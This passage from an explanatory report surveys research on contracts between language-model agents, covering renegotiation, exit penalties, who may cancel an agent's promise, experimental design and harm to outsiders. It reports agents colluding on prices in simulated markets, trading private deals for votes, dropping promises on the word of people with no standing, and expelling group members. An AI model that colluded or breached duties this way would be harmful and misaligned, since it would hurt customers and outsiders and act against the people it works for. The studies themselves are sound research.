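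Completeness here means the expected share of the contract's life before any breach, when the scripted complier does its best to perform. The average was already 93.8%, partly because a third of the negotiations took place in environments where nothing can go wrong. That left limited room for improvement, but a useful clause should still have helped when deliveries were unreliable. The agents may have chosen the wrong clauses. The added instructions mentioned default first, and an agent guarding against default might add a right to stop performing, which protects it after a breach but doesn't prevent one. The measurement also ignored other remedies, so an agent that agreed on a higher price in weeks when tomatoes were expensive would have received no credit.

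### Renegotiation

No list of clauses covers everything, so the parties sometimes have to renegotiate. Suppose that after two deliveries under the $70 contract, the cost of the ingredients rises from $8 to $16 a week. The customer has paid $36. For the three remaining deliveries, the caterer would receive $34 and spend $48, so it would rather stop. But those deliveries are worth $63 to the customer, which is $15 more than they would cost the caterer. Any new price between $48 and $63 for the rest of the contract would leave both sides better off than ending it.

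But the customer can't see the caterer's costs, so a caterer whose ingredients still cost $8 a week can make the same claim and demand the same increase. It would be bluffing, since it would lose the $10 it still expects to gain if it stopped, but the customer may agree rather than risk losing $29. This is the hold-up problem again. A customer that expects its supplier to reopen the price halfway through may insist on a lower price at the start or refuse to pay anything in advance.

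Quick, easy negotiation makes both outcomes more likely. Agents can repair a deal within seconds when costs really have changed, but they can also ask for better terms every week. The parties can limit such demands by tying them to evidence. For example, a contract could allow a new price only if a public index of ingredient prices has risen by more than half, and otherwise keep the old terms in force. This works for tomatoes, which have a market price, but less well for a broken oven.

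The possibility of renegotiation also weakens penalties. After a breach, both sides may do better by forgiving it and continuing than by imposing the penalty, so the penalty is less of a deterrent to an agent that foresees this. ContractSim does not test how models handle any of this, and Sajja and Zimmermann leave renegotiation to future work.

### Paying to leave

A party may also want to get out of a contract entirely. Sandholm and Lesser's *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001), written about software agents long before language models, describes contracts that either party can leave at any time by paying the other a penalty agreed in advance. The larger the penalty, the more committed the parties are, and a very large one makes the contract practically binding.

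In the catering example, the right penalty for the caterer is $29, the amount the customer would lose if the last three deliveries never came.

| Cost of the last three deliveries | Caterer's result if it performs | Caterer's result if it leaves | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | Gains $10 | Loses $29 | Performs |
| $48 | Loses $14 | Loses $29 | Performs |
| $70 | Loses $36 | Loses $29 | Leaves |

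The caterer backs out only when the food would cost more than the $63 it is worth, and the customer ends up equally well off either way. Nobody else has to verify the caterer's costs, because the caterer itself compares them with the penalty. If the penalty were $5, the caterer would also back out when the food would cost $48, and the pair would lose $15.

Such contracts create an incentive to wait. Suppose the caterer's costs have risen to $70 and the customer has found a cheaper supplier, so both want to leave. Whoever withdraws first pays the penalty to the other, who is also released, so each may wait in the hope that the other will withdraw. Sandholm and Lesser showed that the contracts can still raise both parties' expected payoffs, and can enable deals that neither party would accept if it could never withdraw.

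A penalty for leaving is no easier to collect than any other payment. An agent that would withhold the last $10 would presumably withhold the $29 too, so the parties would need to secure it with a deposit or one of the other methods. Setting the amount also requires some idea of what the deal is worth to the customer, and the customer has a reason to exaggerate that value.

### Who can release an agent from its promise

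The simplest change needs no payment. If the customer tells the caterer not to bother with Thursday's soup, the caterer no longer owes it. But the message has to come from someone with the right to send it, which Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) call "standing" in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*. By default, standing belongs to the creditor, the person to whom the agent made the promise. The creditor can delegate it, and the organisation's rules can give it to others. Rank alone does not confer standing, so if an assistant has promised Alice to book a room, Alice's manager cannot cancel the promise unless the rules allow it.

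The researchers tested six models in 1,440 scripted episodes set in a company's chat channel. A colleague asked the agent to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room after the agenda was final, and the script supplied the agent's promise to do it. In some episodes, someone then canceled the request. The condition later came true, and the software recorded whether the agent acted. The results below are from episodes in the main test set that had no policy on who may cancel a request.

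| Model | Dropped the promise though nobody cancelled it | Dropped it on the word of a colleague or bot without standing | Kept to it after the creditor directly cancelled it | Revived it on a colleague's word after the creditor cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 39% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 39% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 0% | 72% |
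| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 58% | 8% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 28% | 0% | 8% |

The column on messages from people without standing counts only cases in which the agent dropped the promise without asking the creditor. An agent that forgets its promises will also seem to obey these messages, so the column has to be compared with the one before it. Llama's 61% is no higher than the rate at which it dropped promises that nobody had cancelled.

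Small and large models made opposite mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge a cancellation and then carry out the task a few turns later. The larger Qwen model never did this after the creditor's own cancellation, but it dropped the promise in 89% of the episodes where a colleague told it outright to do so, and GPT-6.1 Sol did the same in 83%. Sol usually asked the creditor about hints and second-hand reports from colleagues, but it never asked when the same kind of report came from the manager.

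Wei and colleagues then added a one-paragraph policy under which only the person who made a request, or someone they named, could cancel it. Unauthorised releases fell from 64% to 21% for the larger Qwen model and from 28% to 1% for Sol. But GPT-6 Luna carried out 49% of the promises that the creditor or a delegate had cancelled, up from 21%, apparently because it guarded its promises more closely.

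Further tests help to explain this. Telling the agents whom they had made each promise to reduced unauthorised releases, but in three of four models it increased the number of cancelled promises they carried out. A note of whether the promise was still in force reduced that mistake. When the agents kept such a record themselves, four of five models stopped carrying out cancelled promises. With both the record and the policy, GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

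The promises in this experiment were to human colleagues, and no money depended on them. An agent under a contract would also face people with opposing interests who gain from confusing it. The caterer's own manager might tell its agent to skip a delivery. The manager may be entitled to order a breach and accept the consequences, but only the customer can release the caterer from the delivery. The agent has to know whether it was released or told to breach before it tells anyone that nothing is due. A contract could name the people and agents on each side who may cancel or change a duty, and both sides could record every change in a shared log. Without such a rule, a message from a bystander could put an agent in breach when neither party wanted to end the deal.

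## Testing whether a contract changed what the agents did

An agent that keeps a contract may only be doing what it would have done anyway. Suppose two agents sign a contract to limit their requests to a free web service, and both stay within the limit. They may have feared a penalty, learned each other's plans from the conversation, or not needed more data that day. To find out which, a researcher has to run the same task without the contract, then add the conversation, the agreement and the penalty one at a time.

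### Five versions of one experiment

One way to do this is to assign pairs of agents at random to five conditions. The percentages in the table are hypothetical.

| Condition | What the agents have | Pairs that cooperate | What the increase measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Only the game | 10% | – |
| Conversation only | They can also talk, but nobody asks them to accept terms | 40% | Shared plans, information and informal promises |
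| Assigned contract, not enforced | They also sign terms that somebody else wrote | 55% | Having explicit terms |
| Self-negotiated contract, not enforced | They write and sign their own terms | 60% | Having negotiated the terms |
| Self-negotiated contract, enforced | Software also carries out the terms | 90% | Enforcement |

With these numbers, a study that included only the no-contact and enforced-contract conditions would report an increase of 80 percentage points. It couldn't show that conversation accounted for 30 of those points and negotiating the terms for only 5.

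Comparing assigned contracts with self-negotiated ones is fair only if the terms are the same, because agents may write better or worse terms than a researcher would. One remedy is to take each contract that a pair of agents negotiates and assign it to a second pair in the same situation, so that both pairs act under the same text but only the first pair wrote it.

Enforcement raises a similar problem, since agents that expect it may promise less. If the researcher waits until the agents have signed to tell them whether software will enforce the contract, the terms of enforced and unenforced contracts cannot differ for that reason.

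The results also have to include pairs that fail to agree. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs sign a contract and 54 of them cooperate, while only 4 of the other 40 pairs cooperate. Signing seems to raise cooperation from 10% to 90%, but the pairs that signed may already have been willing to cooperate. Overall, 58 of the 100 pairs cooperate. If 58 of 100 other pairs cooperate after conversation alone, the opportunity to sign a contract made no difference to the cooperation rate.

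A sixth condition, an assigned contract with enforcement, would show whether enforcement works without negotiation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a similar setup, a game in which one powerful agent can take more from a shared pool than the others can. GPT-5 in this role exhausted the pool within 2 to 4 rounds when there was no limit on what it took, but the pool lasted all 12 rounds under an enforced cap of $30 per round that nobody had negotiated.

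### Which conditions the studies cover

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured how communication affected cooperation. In each round, five copies of a model received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a pool, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. Without communication, agents contributed something in 59% of decisions. Public messages raised this to 92%, but private messages alone raised it only to 70%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed less often with private messages than with none. Researchers therefore have to report who could read the messages as well as whether agents could communicate.

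The same experiments show how easily two causes can be confused. Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3 contributed in 16% of decisions on its own and in 100% once a manager could punish it, but in that comparison only the groups with a manager could talk. In the separate test of conversation, Grok reached 95% with no manager, so most of the apparent effect of punishment may have come from talking.

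*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) is the closest test of terms that agents write themselves. Groups of six copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game with no rules, with rules they had proposed and voted on, or with rules that a search program had found beforehand. The agents could send messages in all three conditions, and no software enforced the rules. On a score that combines productivity, survival and free-riding, with a maximum of about 0.60, groups got 0.33 without rules, 0.38 with their own rules, and 0.47 with the search program's rules.

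The imposed rules differed from the ones the agents wrote, so this result doesn't show that agents follow other people's rules more readily than their own. The imposed rules required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to pay to punish anyone who gave less. The agents set themselves less demanding targets, such as a minimum of 7 tokens, and in 30 runs across three games they never proposed paying to punish anyone. The search program had also tuned the imposed rules to this score. Giving one group's rules to another group would have separated the quality of the rules from the effect of having written them.

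Rules can change people's behavior more when people have a say in them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) traces how experiments moved from imposed rules to rules that groups choose themselves. In one experiment it cites, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman let people vote on a fine for defecting, and a computer overruled some of the votes at random. The fine increased cooperation more when the vote had decided it than when the computer had.

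But results from people may not carry over to language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares the two in a game where players can pay to punish each other. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but lowered the simulated agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) compared groups of agents that could only talk with groups that could also make laws, which software carried out. Each group of five shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each agent needed seven fish per round. Agents wrote proposed laws as short computer programs, saw a test run of each, and voted on it. When fish were plentiful, the group lasted to the end without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs with conversation alone and 75% of runs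 with laws. When fish were scarce, the laws did not clearly improve survival.

These laws are not strictly contracts, because a majority could impose them on an agent that voted no. The difference also includes the effect of whatever the agents learned from the test runs, which could help them plan even if no law passed.

The table places these studies, and the main ones from earlier sections, in the five conditions.

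| Study | No contact | Conversation only | Assigned, not enforced | Self-negotiated, not enforced | Self-negotiated, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues (CoopEval) | Yes | | | | Yes, chosen by vote |
| Wyse and colleagues (CT-Bench) | | | | Promises made during play | Yes |
| Sajja and Zimmermann (ContractSim, performance stage) | | | Yes, with scripted partners | | |
| Shi and colleagues (*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*) | | | Announcements only | | |
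| Seyedin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Niranjani and colleagues | | Yes | Imposed rules | Rules chosen by vote | |
| Rehm | | Yes | | | Laws passed by vote |

Players in CT-Bench's "no contract" condition still accepted promises during play, and these were contracts that nobody enforced. The improvement with programmatic trading contracts is therefore closer to the effect of enforcement than to the whole effect of having an agreement, although the contracts also gave players a round of negotiation before the game.

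None of these studies compares agents that negotiated a contract with agents that were simply given the same terms. They therefore don't show whether agents are more likely to keep a contract they wrote themselves.

### How much one result can vary

On CT-Bench's mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 46% of games with a prose contract and 61% without a contract. Suppose each figure came from 120 independent games, one for each combination of 20 boards and six models. The standard error of the difference would be

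√(0.46 × 0.54/120 + 0.61 × 0.39/120) ≈ 0.064

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the interval for the gap of 15 percentage points would run from about 2.5 to 27.5 points. The prose contract could have done very little harm or a great deal.

But the games were not independent, because the same boards and models appeared in both conditions. This can make the comparison more precise, because a hard board lowers both figures and part of its effect cancels out of the difference. If the two results for the same board and model had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would narrow to about 4.6 to 25.4 points.

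Predictions about other models are more uncertain. When copies of the same model played each other on these boards, the prose contract lowered GPT-4.1's average score from 61 to 47 but raised Qwen3-30B's from 6 to 43. Six models are a small sample when the effect varies this much. If the 15-point gap were an average of six model-level gaps with a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval for the average over similar models would run from about −11 to 41, so it would not rule out the possibility that prose contracts help.

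Wyse and colleagues found a similar loss in the version where players traded chips directly, with the prose contract lowering the normalised joint reward on the same type of board from 0.93 to 0.64. The harm is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in a few games, though it may be specific to these six models.

Researchers using CT-Bench would learn more from new boards than from more games on the same boards. In GPT-4.1's repeated games, whether both players finished varied more than twice as much between boards as between runs on the same board.

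Group experiments have a similar problem. Seyedin and colleagues ran Gemini groups without messages or a manager in two experiments. The agents contributed in 96% of decisions in one experiment and 55.5% in the other. Both percentages are imprecise because the 500 decisions behind each came from only five independent groups, whose members responded to one another for 20 rounds.

Testing many hypotheses also raises the risk of a false positive. Rehm matched 40 runs with laws to 40 without them in the plentiful fishery. Laws did better in 12 of the pairs and worse in 3, and the other pairs tied. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and six independent tests have a 26% chance of producing at least one result below 5% by luck. Correcting for the six comparisons raises the 3.5% to 21%, so the benefit of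 laws is plausible but not established.

### Other explanations for a difference

The instructions given to agents can create much of the problem that a contract then solves. For example, CT-Bench's selfish prompt may lower cooperation when there is no contract, which leaves more room for a contract to improve it. Small changes in wording can have large effects. In one of Rehm's tests, agents voted to remove themselves from the group 2.5% of the time, and a single sentence raised that to 91%. Researchers could repeat all the conditions with several prompts, including the brief instructions that ordinary users write.

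Self-play can make a contract look more or less useful than it would be in a market with different models. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, copies of Qwen Plus that could talk to each other contributed in 62% of decisions. When one copy joined four Claude agents, cooperation stayed at 99.5% with no manager. A contract that helped a group of Qwen agents might not have raised cooperation in the mixed group. CoopEval reduces this problem by pairing every model with every other.

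A model may also recognise the prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs, even when the actions have neutral names, and repeat a familiar solution from the many textbooks and articles that discuss the game. Changing the story is a partial check. Sajja and Zimmermann still found substantial rates of breach when they replaced the caterer with a hotel cleaner or a provider of computing services. A stricter test changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. Niranjani and colleagues made the shared pool shrink by a quarter, so that every contribution destroyed value. Groups with imposed rules to contribute everything then scored 0.48, worse than groups with no rules (0.51) or their own rules (0.54).

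The measured effect also includes a judge model's mistakes, such as any moves that CT-Bench's judge wrongly refused to cover. Researchers could remove these mistakes by having people settle the terms of a sample of contracts and then having software apply those terms.

Models that measure the outcome can make mistakes too. Seyedin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to turn vague promises into numbers, with a "medium" contribution counted as about 11 tokens. An agent that promised a medium amount and gave 5 would count as deceptive, although it might have considered 5 a medium amount.

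The choice of score can also hide large differences. Seyedin and colleagues counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. On that measure, Claude cooperated fully with or without public messages, although its average contribution doubled from 10 tokens to 20.

Rehm found that when the fishery could no longer feed five agents, two changes each raised the survival rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, or 11 of 40 runs. One let the agents reason for longer before they acted, and in all 11 successful runs they removed at least one member. The other gave the group a stock of 100 units to share, and in 10 of the 11 successful runs all five agents remained. The survival rate was the same because it counted starvation, but not expulsion, as failure.

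A total also doesn't show how the parties divided it. CT-Bench reports a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when both players score the same and 0.5 when one gets everything. The coefficient was 0.18 without a contract, 0.12 with the programmatic trading contract and 0.21 with the prose one. A lower coefficient can mislead, because it may only mean that the richer player lost points. Reporting each party's result next to what it would have got without the contract is clearer.

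### Who else pays for an agreement

Most of these games contain only the agents that make the agreement. In a market, an agreement may also harm other people. For example, two sellers that keep undercutting each other face a social dilemma, which they could solve for themselves by fixing prices, but their customers would pay more.

Suppose two caterers can each make a lunch for $8. Eighty customers value a lunch at $15 and 20 value it at $12. If the caterers compete, the price falls to $9 and everyone buys. If they agree to charge $14, the 20 who value it at $12 don't buy.

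| | Competing at $9 | Agreeing on $14 |
|---|---|---|
| The two sellers' profit | $100 | $480 |
| The customers' gain | $540 | $80 |
| Total | $640 | $560 |

If an experiment measured only the outcomes for sellers, the result would look like a great success. The traveler's dilemma in CoopEval has the same structure but no buyers, so its score cannot reflect harm to buyers.

Human cartels are hard to maintain because each member gains by secretly undercutting the others, and courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements. A program that automatically fined any seller for lowering its price would remove these obstacles. So the features that help a contract sustain cooperation would also make it useful to a cartel.

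Language-model agents have colluded in simulated markets. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues found that sellers were more inclined to collude when they could message each other, and that some models colluded more readily than others. Andon Labs reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded rival agents to charge the same prices in a simulated vending-machine business. These tests show that agents can reach such agreements, but not how often they would in real markets, where the law and human competitors also affect prices.

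An agreement can harm outsiders without involving prices. Seyedin and colleagues let groups elect the manager who handed out rewards and punishments. When the job was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen made private deals. When it paid 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made them too, and Qwen's rate more than doubled to 26 deals per 100 decisions. A candidate and a voter who trade favours for a vote may both benefit while the other members get a worse manager.

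Commitment can also make threats more effective, as Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025. Suppose agent A threatens to flood agent B's website with requests unless B pays $4. The attack would cost A $1 and B $5. If A is free to change its mind, B can ignore the threat, since A would lose $1 by attacking and gain nothing. If A can bind itself to attack unless B pays, B does better to pay $4 than to lose $5.

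The two agents might then sign a contract and keep it. Both would be better off than if the attack had happened, but B would be $4 worse off than if they had never met. This is another reason to include a condition with no contact, because comparing the contract only with failed negotiations would make extortion look like a benefit. To detect harm to others, researchers could add a customer or a competitor that has no say in the contract, and record its payoff in every condition.

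### Trials of agents trading with each other

Market trials could test contracts under more realistic conditions, but the early ones focus on reaching a deal. Researchers at Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an offer. The agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Each transaction ends with the payment, so the simulation doesn't test whether a business would deliver what it sold.

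Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real goods. Employees told Claude agents what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents negotiated for them without asking for approval of each deal. The employees then exchanged the goods themselves. They were colleagues who would meet again at work, so even a perfect record of delivery would be weak evidence of whether agents or strangers would deliver.

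The companies behind the logo sale, ClawBank and Shodai, say that their agents also carried out the contract, but there is nothing to compare the sale with. A marketplace could run a better field test by holding the buyer's payment in escrow for a random half of its deals, telling the agents only after they had signed, and comparing how many sellers in each half delivered on time.
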